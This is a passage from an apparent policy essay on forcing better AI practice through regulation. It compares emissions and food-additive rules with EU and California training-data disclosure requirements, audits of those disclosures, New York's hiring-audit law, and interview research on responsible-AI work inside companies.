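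The official emissions test was easy for a car's software to recognize because the car runs on a large treadmill and follows a speed prescribed for every second of about half an hour. Researchers at West Virginia University first found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by driving two Volkswagens on the road with portable instruments. They measured nitrogen oxides at roughly 5 to 35 times the limit. A BMW diesel in the same study mostly stayed within the limit.

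The BMW result suggests that the requirement Volkswagen faced was expensive but possible to meet. In its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that its staff had realized they couldn't design a diesel that would both meet the American limits and attract enough customers. As with OpenAI's claim about copyrighted text, "cannot" meant that the company could not comply and still sell the product it wanted to sell.

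The main finding about American cars holds despite the fraud. Jacobsen and colleagues also examined millions of inspections of used cars and readings from roadside sensors, which defeat devices are not thought to affect. Emissions from used cars had fallen too, though the sensors are too imprecise to confirm exactly how much. But if the EPA had relied only on its standard test, it would have kept certifying cars that polluted heavily.

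### The Delaney Clause and the meaning of zero

The Delaney Clause, named after New York congressman James Delaney, barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving any food additive found "to induce cancer in man or animal", whatever the dose. Congress applied a similar clause to color additives in 1960.

A manufacturer can easily obey this rule for a substance it adds on purpose, by leaving it out. Traces such as pesticide left in tomato paste or a drug left in meat are harder to eliminate. In the 1950s chemists could typically measure contaminants in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, a thousand times less. Food that had seemed to contain none of a chemical in 1958 could therefore fail a test in 1985 without having changed. Something similar happened with diethylstilbestrol, a hormone that made cattle grow faster. In 1962 Congress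 allowed its use as long as approved tests found no residue in meat. More sensitive methods later found some in beef liver, and the FDA banned the drug for cattle in 1979.

The FDA tried to make the rule workable through interpretation. In 1982 it decided that the clause applied to an additive as a whole and not to each impurity in it, and an appeals court accepted this in 1984. In 1986 the FDA approved two cosmetic dyes that caused cancer in animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, arguing that the law allowed an exception for negligible risks. It estimated a user's lifetime risk at no more than 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. If all 240 million Americans of the time had faced those risks, the orange dye would have caused at most about 0.01 cancers and the red dye about 27.

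In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial but held that Congress had allowed no exception. The EPA, which sets pesticide limits, then tried to make a similar exception for four pesticides in processed food, and another appeals court rejected it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992).

Strict enforcement would not necessarily have made food safer. In 1987 the National Academy of Sciences pointed out that the Delaney clause could keep out a new pesticide with a slight cancer risk while older, more dangerous ones stayed in use, a problem it called the Delaney paradox. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from all exposures combined, normally with an extra margin for children. It also gave the EPA ten years to recheck about 9,700 existing limits.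 By 2006 the agency had concluded that it should revoke about 3,200 of them and change another 1,200. The softer standard, combined with a required review and a deadline, probably changed more than the ban on any trace had.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a dye used in candy and some medicines, because it causes cancer in male rats. The FDA said that the tumors come from a hormonal process that does not occur in people, but that the clause required it to withdraw approval anyway. Food companies have until January 2027 to comply and can use other colors. The FDA had known about the tumors for decades. It banned the dye in cosmetics in 1990 but allowed it in food for another 35 years, and acted only after campaigners filed a petition.

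### Conditions for forcing better AI

Five conditions help explain why the exhaust limits worked: a measurable outcome, an identifiable technical path, few regulated companies, credible sanctions and a regulator able to test. The table applies the three technical conditions to the exhaust and pesticide rules and to literal versions of the AI requirements.

| Requirement | Can anyone measure the outcome? | Is there a technical path? | Can a regulator test it? |
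|---|---|---|---|
| 90% less exhaust | Yes, in grams per mile | Catalysts, already shown in experiments | Yes, if it also tests on the road |
| No trace of a pesticide in processed food | Yes, at ever smaller amounts | Only giving up the pesticide | Yes |
| Error-free web data | No, because "error" has no agreed meaning | None | Only by sampling, for errors it has defined |
| Complete deletion from a model | Partly, through attempts to recover the data | Retraining; nothing cheap and reliable | Yes for retraining, through logs and data; otherwise only in part |
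| Resistance to every attack | No, only to attacks that someone has tried | None for an open-ended chatbot | Only for known attacks |

Only a few companies train the largest models, so a regulator could follow each one closely, as the EPA did with carmakers. Far more companies build hiring or credit tools on those models. Sanctions are more credible when at least one competitor meets the standard, because the regulator can then block a single product without closing an industry. Apertus could be an example of a model that respects websites' opt-outs, though not of one that matches the best models.

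A law could force developers to reduce the rate of particular defects, such as identity numbers in web text or wrong labels in a hiring dataset. The Clean Air Act similarly required a 90% cut in emissions rather than their elimination. A law could not force developers to produce error-free web data, because nobody could tell when they had succeeded. To measure the defect rate, an inspector would have to choose the sample and check it with methods the developer did not know in advance. Otherwise the developer could adjust its filters to catch only what the inspector looks for and leave the rest of the data unchanged.

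Deletion is a mixed case. Regulators could require periodic retraining now, at considerable cost, or require designs that make retraining cheaper. They could also try to force better approximate unlearning by limiting how much more of the deleted information an outsider can recover from the model, after a set amount of further training, than from a model that never saw it. That would be a bigger gamble than the one on catalysts. Researchers have built such tests, but no cheap method passes them reliably, so a fixed deadline would need something like the one-year suspension.

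Regulators could probably force more progress on robustness if they did not demand perfection. Testers can already measure how long experts need to defeat a model's safeguards, and the large differences between models suggest that some developers could do much better. A law could set a minimum number of expert hours and raise it every few years. For products such as email assistants, it could instead require designs that block specified actions whatever text the model processes. Testers would need to vary their attacks without warning, because a developer could prepare for a fixed test much as Volkswagen did. If the law instead required that no attack ever succeed, an unchanged model could pass one year and fail the next because attack methods had improved, just as better chemistry made the Delaney Clause harder to meet.

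## Audits of what AI companies publish about their training data

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data in public, but not to prove that the data are accurate. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers have had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content with each new model since August 2025. They can do this with existing technology, so if companies write vague documents mainly because they face impossible rules, these summaries should be much less vague.

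### What the European form requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers have to use. The form begins with general information about the provider, the model and the size of the data. The middle part contains most of the detail, and its requirements depend on the source of the data. The last part covers the steps the provider took to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

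| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type (text, images and so on); a general description of the rest |
| Datasets licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names, if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
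| The provider's own crawling | Crawler names, purposes and behavior; dates; kinds of websites; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
| Users | Whether it trained on conversations with its AI or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Output of other AI models | Names of those on the market; a description of the others |

Some of these fields are deliberately coarse. For the total amount of text, a provider ticks one of three boxes: less than one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion, or more than ten trillion. The top of the middle range is ten thousand times the bottom. Apertus, with 15 trillion tokens, and Qwen3, with 36 trillion, would both fall in the top range. The advocacy group Open Future had proposed precise figures, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticized the Commission for settling for broad ranges.

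The list of domain names is much more specific, and is probably the most useful field for people who want to know whether a company copied their website. Large developers list the top 10% of domains, so if a crawler took content from 20 million domains, the list would contain two million names and fit in a file of about 40 megabytes. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. An illustrator's small personal site would probably not appear on either list. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers tell site owners on request whether they used a particular site.

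The Commission gave two reasons for not requiring a full list of works. The Act requires only a summary, which according to a recital should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission also wanted to protect trade secrets, such as the exact mix of sources and how developers select and clean the data. It therefore asked for less detail about licensed data, since publishers already know what they have licensed, and more about public datasets, whose contents are not secret.

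Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 can leave gaps in what they publish about their training data if they can't find the information despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They have to state and justify each gap. Newer models have no such general exception, unlike products under the conflict minerals rule. A provider that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission.

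### How the researchers grade a summary

The form comes with no guidance on how to judge a completed copy. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) therefore breaks it into 242 small checks. For example, one check is whether a provider gives its name, and another is whether it gives contact details. An answer earns 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if missing or too obscure to use. Important questions carry more weight.

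They combine these marks into two scores, transparency and usefulness, and convert each to a letter grade from A+ to F. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness score measures whether people can access the information and understand it well enough to act on it, for example by making a copyright claim.

The grades do not measure legal compliance. A summary can lose marks without breaking any rule, because Blankvoort and colleagues count optional fields as mandatory to reward companies that volunteer more. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result rather than scoring it independently. The team had not yet tested the method with copyright owners or anyone else the summaries are for. They say they sometimes struggled to define an ideal answer, because the Commission had not explained why it chose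 some fields and left out others.

### The first five

In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found none. They did find four from smaller developers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that followed a similar structure but did not claim to be the official summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness | Main problems |
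|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Some irrelevant text |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI, which makes image generators | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | No company contact details or version information |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing models | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | A missing field on synthetic data; a web page that is hard to save |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | Readers have to look in other documents for details of public datasets |
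| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | Missing sections; answers that don't address the question |

In the Phi-4 document, which received a very low mark, the entry on whether the developer used public data reads "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", so a reader can't tell whether it did. SpeakLeash used an optional comment field to explain that Bielik's data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources, and included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. Someone who had written Kashubian articles would know that the model might have learned from them, and a company that wanted a model for medical advice would know to look for a different one.

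Microsoft has a partial excuse because it released Phi-4 several months before August 2025, so under the transitional rule it doesn't have to publish an official summary until August 2027. Blankvoort and colleagues graded the document anyway because someone looking for a summary would reasonably take it for one.

The high scores also need some qualification, because if a provider answers "no" to a question such as whether it used crawlers, the rest of that section drops out of the score. This is fair, but it makes the form easier for developers with simple data. Bria AI trained only on licensed images, about which the form requires little. Apertus and SmolLM3 used public collections compiled by others, so most of the questions about crawling did not apply to them. Blankvoort and colleagues conclude that developers can produce good summaries, but these examples don't quite show that a company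 with its own huge crawler could do so as easily.

Small differences in score also mean little. Blankvoort and colleagues say a summary's overall score is the average of its section scores, but averaging their published section scores for usefulness gives about 70% for SmolLM3 and 83% for Bielik, which reverses the order in the table. The weights may explain the difference. Phi-4 comes last by a wide margin either way.

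### From none to eighty

The largest developers were slow to publish anything. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March that no leading developer had yet published a summary.

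The Commission gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published its count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found summaries from companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The running list on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* site has since grown to 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The share of listed models with a summary has stayed at a little under two thirds because companies keep releasing new models.

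The count of 46 models with missing summaries, 14 of them Google's, is preliminary and probably somewhat too high. The Commission lets a provider use one summary for several models if the content would be identical, and a variant's summary only has to cover the additional training. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab acknowledged that OpenAI might not need a separate one if Sol is based on Luna. Bria AI is also on the list, although it has earned high grades for two other summaries, so some missing summaries may just be late.

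The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries.

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or A+ | 6 | 7 |
| B or B+ | 9 | 4 |
| C or C+ | 46 | 26 |
| D or D+ | 3 | 26 |
| F | 0 | 1 |

Most of the best grades went to developers that publish their training data or license all of it, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. All eight of Anthropic's also received a D+ for usefulness, and Google's two received a C.

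### What companies left out

In its August review, the lab found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but did not say which version they had used. New versions appear regularly, so nobody can check whether a particular page was included without knowing the version. Website owners need to know a crawler's name to block it, but Mistral and some others did not name theirs. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter out illegal content. The form asks for a list of domains, but no provider had said which websites it crawled.

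The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". This is the researchers' judgment about motives, which grades can't establish. But their findings do fit documentation theater, meaning documents produced to show compliance that don't let a reader check or act on anything, since a summary graded D+ for usefulness comes close to that description.

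Technical impossibility does not explain these gaps well. A developer can easily name its crawlers, and an engineer who downloaded a version of Common Crawl would know which one it was. Domain lists take more work, because the developer has to keep each page's address through all the filtering, but the raw records may well exist. According to PPC Land's *Meta leaked scraping list reveals massive content harvesting operation*, Meta employees told Drop Site News that an internal tool records every address the company's crawlers have visited.

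Companies have other reasons to keep quiet. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that copyright lawsuits have given developers an incentive to be opaque. Publishers could use a list of domains to decide whether to sue, and competitors could use it to find good data. But the Commission considered trade secrets when it drew up the form and still decided that developers should publish the list. A company that disagrees could say so in its summary or challenge the requirement in court, but a vague answer lets it withhold the list without arguing its case.

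The form's poor design also contributed. Blankvoort and colleagues found that its open-ended text fields led even well-meaning developers to fill it in differently. They recommend more structured questions, a guide to what each answer should contain, and a central website for all the summaries, which are currently hard to find. For example, OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

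Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers whose summaries they had found in January, and only the Apertus team had replied by the time they wrote. The team accepted the audit's criticisms and said it would take them into account in its next summary, but the summary for Apertus 1.5 received a B+ for transparency, down from an A.

### What a document can't show about practice

A company that publishes a poor summary may still handle its data well. It may do more than it publishes, as some of the nonprofits that Brandtner studied did, and the public does not see the technical documentation that developers must prepare for regulators.

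A good summary doesn't prove good practice, because outsiders can check whether an answer is clear and consistent, but usually not whether it is true. A company that falsely answered "no" to the question about user data could get full marks for that section if nothing public contradicted it. Even disclosures in court can be doubtful. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, Meta told copyright plaintiffs that it had trained an AI tool on nine issues of magazines spanning 17 years, and the judge said this seemed "rather fanciful".

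Summaries also leave out many of the decisions that shape a dataset. Orr points out that a reader who knows what a dataset contains still knows little about why the developer included it. Nobody outside the companies knows how their crawlers prioritize pages, although research suggests that such choices can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites. Orr adds that developers make these decisions as they go along and later describe them as an orderly process, which makes it harder to see that they could have decided otherwise.

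Orr therefore doubts that more detailed lists alone would make developers accountable. Orr is right about bias, which depends heavily on how a developer selects and weights its sources. The argument is less convincing for copyright and opt-outs, because a newspaper that finds its domain on a list can ask the developer to explain, or sue, without knowing why the developer crawled it.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosure to nutrition labels on food and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on what makes disclosures effective. A calorie count is useful because shoppers can use it to compare products. The Commission's size ranges don't allow a similar comparison between leading models, since nearly all of them probably fall in the top range.

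### California's twelve topics

California's looser rule, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, including systems released as far back as 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data. The law exempts some security, aviation and defense systems, but not small companies. It does not specify how detailed the summary must be, and it sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair business practices.

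OpenAI's first disclosure covered its systems together and listed public internet sources, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gave about 2018 as the start of collection. Orr notes that copyright holders couldn't tell from it whether their work was included. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) described both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures as high-level and general, "OpenAI's particularly so".

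Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro, published in late 2025, was similarly general. As quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), it mentioned data that the company acquires or generates in its business operations or gets directly from its workforce, a description that could cover almost anything Google owns. When Thinking Machines released its Inkling model in 2026, the programmer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying data document. It disclosed that the data included some public-domain material and some that might be subject to intellectual property rights, which is true of nearly any large collection of web pages.

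xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, published a disclosure of this general kind but also went to court. It sued on 29 December 2025, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It argued that California was compelling it to speak, that the law was too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to the state taking its property. Even a partial account of its sources, xAI said, could show rivals what to collect. California replied that the law requires factual information to help consumers choose between products, which the MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) summary quotes its attorney general as calling "classic commercial speech". Courts generally allow more regulation of commercial speech than of other kinds.

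Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

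The vague disclosures have become part of the legal argument. Sokhansanj points out that if California accepts what OpenAI and Anthropic posted, xAI will find it much harder to claim that compliance requires giving up valuable secrets. The state's lawyers have argued that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a particular secret it would have to reveal. This defense is probably sensible, but it would make it awkward for the state to demand more detail later. California may come to accept thin summaries, as Edelman's judges accepted companies' own structures, but it would do so because a stricter reading could get the law struck down.

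### Broader measures of openness

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score each developer on 100 indicators. These cover training data and much else, including computing power, safety tests and how people use the developer's models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, when many companies gave the researchers information they had not previously published. It fell to about 40 in December 2025, partly because the indicators and the companies included had changed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Orr notes that training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least.

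IBM had the highest score in December 2025, with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, with 14 each. Yet four of IBM's Granite models are on the AI Accountability Lab's list of models without an EU summary, while xAI has two graded summaries and Midjourney has one. If the lab is right that IBM had to publish summaries for those models, a company can be very open in general and still fail to publish a required document. A regulator that only counted summaries would rank IBM below xAI and Midjourney.

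Model cards are an older, voluntary form of disclosure. Mitchell and colleagues proposed them in 2019 as short documents describing what a model is for, how well it works and where it fails. Liang and colleagues (2024) analyzed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face's site. Of the models on the site, 44.2% had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The figures are several years old, and most of the models came from individuals and small teams with no legal duty to document anything.

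Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with higher downloads afterwards. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had cards with every recommended section, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. People who create popular datasets probably expect their documentation to be read, and good documentation may also attract users. Both studies suggest that a developer can gain from an informative document, at least when its readers are potential users and not people who might sue.

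### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is a useful comparison because employers could comply using ordinary arithmetic. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city has had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its results are bad, although publishing them might help someone sue for discrimination.

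For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

Most of the other employers may have done nothing illegal. Some probably used no such tool. The law also covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer could decide that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than anything else, and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues called these cases "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law.

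The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When they phoned the city's information line to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected three quarters of the calls.

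Employers probably ignored this law because they could decide for themselves whether it covered them, had little to gain from publishing unfavorable figures, and faced a small chance of a small fine (up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones). They could have complied, since most of the cost of an audit is a consultant's fee.

AI developers responded much more strongly to the European rule, which carries fines thousands of times larger. Leading developers had published no summaries in March 2026, but most had published at least one by early August, when the Commission's powers took effect. They probably filled in the form because they expected enforcement, but they had not yet included the list of domains. The Commission can check for that list without knowing anything about how a model works.

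## Interviews and surveys inside AI companies

Researchers have asked engineers and the colleagues who review their products whether engineers changed how they work, because a published summary can't show this. Most of this research concerns "responsible AI", the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety.

### More roles and tools, but little priority

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of this work, all peer-reviewed and drawing on evidence from people who work on AI in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases by keyword, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The search ended in August 2025.

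All nine reviewers had written papers that qualified for the review, and five of them work at Microsoft Research. One of the five, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the paper that introduced Fairlearn, a Microsoft toolkit for detecting bias. The review counts the growing use of such toolkits as progress. Much of what it says about companies is unflattering, but a team without industry ties might have been more skeptical about that progress.

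Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 of the studies with an average of 27 participants. Another 28 studies used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three observed people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore provides much better evidence of what staff say than of what any policy or tool achieves.

Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as part of their job. If anyone tested a model for bias, it was usually because of a public scandal or a colleague's personal interest. Studies since 2023 more often describe staff with dedicated roles, regular tests and internal audits. At some companies, good documentation of a model's evaluations counts toward an employee's performance targets. Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which makes it some of the better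 evidence of a change in attitudes. The practitioners said people around them had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. Most other comparisons involve different people at different times. Later researchers could also recruit from ethics jobs that hardly existed in 2019, which may account for some of the apparent improvement.

More than 120 of the papers report that staff lack the necessary expertise or training, and more than 120 report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other AI work. These counts show how often researchers encountered a problem, but not what share of companies have it. In one study, practitioners ran all the fairness measures in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to support a claim that their model was fair.

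The staff in these studies mostly blame the gap between policy and practice on a lack of time, money, training or support from managers. They seldom say that a task is technically impossible, and most of the tasks, such as testing a hiring tool for bias or recording where a dataset came from, are feasible. Much of the gap would probably exist even if companies could meet every rule.

Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles, committees and documents could turn into "symbolic compliance", their term for ceremonial compliance. They cite Edelman's work on legal endogeneity and suggest something similar may already be happening with AI. The evidence for this is mostly practitioners' worry that their work is becoming a box-ticking exercise. In their review, they also found that companies often write policies and hire staff because they expect a law, before anyone can enforce it. They recommend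 that regulators ask companies to show how they acted on the risks they identified.

### Influence without authority

In *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer examined how ethics staff try to change products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, or had done so in the previous three years. Most were engineers, product managers or researchers. Half came from social media companies and half from companies that sell to other businesses.

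Ethics staff usually don't control any product, so they have to persuade the product team, which decides what to build and when to release it. The most effective argument participants described was that the law required a change. One participant said that a single lawyer's word on this would "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". It also worked to present a problem such as offensive output as a defect that would drive customers away. During a crisis, such as an election or a wave of bad publicity, managers let ethics staff intervene more forcefully, and some of the temporary fixes they made became permanent projects.

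A concern that fits none of these arguments is unlikely to be addressed. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to proceed if fixing a problem would harm the product's results and the problem posed no legal risk in the near future. Relying on the law also led some teams to move so many people to compliance that work on explainability and users' control over products suffered. The study's title adapts "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

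Ethics staff had much more freedom to measure problems than to fix them, since measuring rarely delays a launch. An applied scientist recalled that, for one major product, the team was told that it had three months, that it should do its best, and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, which would have looked good in an audit of its documents.

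Outsiders tend to find the achievements of ethics staff disappointing, while colleagues may regard the same staff as radicals. Ahlawat and colleagues take this observation from Richmond Wong's research on user-experience professionals, who design how people interact with products. The two groups probably have different expectations. Outsiders judge the final product by the company's published principles, so they notice the compromises. A product manager has a schedule to keep and sees someone who wants to delay a launch over a harm that nobody can quantify. Ahlawat and colleagues' study didn't test this explanation directly, because it interviewed ethics staff and not the product managers who overruled them.

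### What engineers do when they can't satisfy a rule

Wang and Groth (2026) come closest to asking this question in *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*. Their team interviewed 14 practitioners in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten were technical staff, mostly at banks, transport companies and other large organizations, and four were compliance staff at audit firms.

Participants repeatedly said they could not reliably carry out deletion requests. They could remove a person's record from the main table, but traces remained in old copies, in statistics calculated from the record and in models already trained on it. One engineer called retraining "expensive or infeasible". Bank models are usually far smaller than language models, so many of these companies could probably afford to retrain them. Their larger problem may be not knowing where all the copies are, which better record-keeping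 would solve.

The researchers also presented hypothetical situations, so that participants could answer without admitting to breaking a rule. In one, another company supplies a promising dataset with incomplete information about its origin. Several participants said they would refuse to use it until someone had confirmed that it was collected lawfully, even if managers objected. Another said the team might try it "just to see if it helps", while knowing that this fell short of the legal standard. When asked about an audit, many admitted that they couldn't produce all the required documentation.

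Engineers and lawyers may also disagree about what a rule requires. Wang and Groth found that legal teams took accuracy to mean that each person's record was correct, while engineers looked at statistical patterns across the whole dataset. An engineer could therefore honestly report that a dataset was accurate even if it contained thousands of wrong addresses.

A related survey, reported in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (Wang, Irion and colleagues, 2026), asked about everyday habits without mentioning legal duties, which gave respondents less reason to exaggerate their compliance. It received 185 full responses from 24 EU countries. Only half of the respondents said they verified data for accuracy, and 41% reported missing documentation. Checks were often partial because checking everything would take too many resources. The most common practice, at 66%, was filling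 in missing values, which often means inserting an estimate. This can make a dataset more complete but less accurate, so two requirements in the same sentence of Article 10 can conflict.

Respondents who worked with legal teams knew an average of 3.8 legal aspects of handling personal data, compared with 1.9 for those who didn't. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend closer cooperation with legal teams. The recommendation is sensible, but the survey can't show that cooperation caused the difference. People who handle sensitive data have more reason both to learn the rules and to talk to lawyers.

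An older study, *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022), describes more drastic responses, based on interviews with 23 entrepreneurs at 20 American AI startups. One had considered a tool that would identify normal medical tests, and so would have to rule out every possible problem. She said FDA approval would require her company to "do better than humanly possible", which contributed to its decision to move away from AI products. Another thought the agency asked for relatively little data but objected to the cost of providing it, and some entrepreneurs looked for loopholes.

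Startups also faced demands from investors and customers, some of whom expected any good model to be at least 90% accurate. One entrepreneur explained that a company could reach that figure by changing the measure. If a model gives a ranked list of guesses, the company can count it as correct when the right answer is among the top five guesses instead of the top three. This raises the score without changing the model. Some American states similarly made more schools pass by changing the formula.

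### Specialists, missing results and late paperwork

The interviews contain examples of two of Meyer and Rowan's signs of decoupling, unexamined delegation and missing data on results.

Delegation sometimes left nobody in charge. A data analyst in Wang and Groth's study had assumed that the lawyers were reviewing certain procedures, while the lawyers assumed that the analysts were controlling them. A compliance employee described teams that felt "free to do whatever we want" between one legal approval and the next major review. The problem is worse when several companies contribute to a product. According to Deng and colleagues, the developer of a general-purpose model may have no access to data about the people who use it.

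Information about results was often missing as well. The ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could explain in detail how they found and measured problems, but many didn't know how product teams had weighed their findings. The study recommends tracking how often an update exceeds the company's limit on some measure of bias and still gets approved. A company that already tests for this bias could easily count these cases, so technical difficulty is a poor reason for not having the figure. Other results, such as the harm that a change prevented, are much harder to measure.

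Paperwork also tended to come late. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report that translated the team's technical work into plain language. Teams often had to reconstruct why they had used a particular piece of data, which is the "detective work" in the study's title. An engineer said their team drew diagrams of where data had come from only "when something goes wrong". A document written after a decision can't influence it, even if the document is accurate. Its author may also be tempted to supply a better reason than the team had at the time.

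Most of this sounds more like people coping as best they can than deliberately faking compliance. Wang and Groth conclude that the trade-offs people described "are not signs of neglect". Interviews can't really establish that, because someone who deliberately neglected a duty has little reason to tell a researcher. They are better evidence that unplanned decoupling happens than that deliberate decoupling is rare.

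### When paperwork changed a decision

The clearest cases come from companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study that had established release reviews. Product teams had to document risks and test results before a launch. Participants said that senior leaders appeared to read these documents closely, questioned data that looked cherry-picked, and asked how the team had decided what to test. Ethics staff then required essential changes before the release and scheduled less urgent ones for later. At some companies these reviews had begun as voluntary, and ethics staff had pleaded with product teams to take part. The reviews became compulsory once senior managers supported them.

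The ethics team had only partial influence over one generative AI product. After evaluating possible harms, it wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused to limit a feature it considered exciting to sell, but accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Written guidance can also help people notice risks. In a study cited by Deng and colleagues, practitioners said a Google guidebook on designing AI products had helped them see risks to customers that they had overlooked. Deng and colleagues also cite Karen Boyd's 2021 finding that datasheets, which describe a dataset's origin and limits, help engineers notice ethical issues in training data. Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it, and the release reviews had more effect because people read the documents before the launch and could delay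 it.

### Who takes part, and who doesn't

Few of these studies concern the companies that train the largest models. Deng and colleagues note that most existing work examines older kinds of machine learning, and they call for research on laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. A bank engineer's account of the difficulty of tracing customer records is little help in understanding how a developer handles trillions of words from the web. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia.

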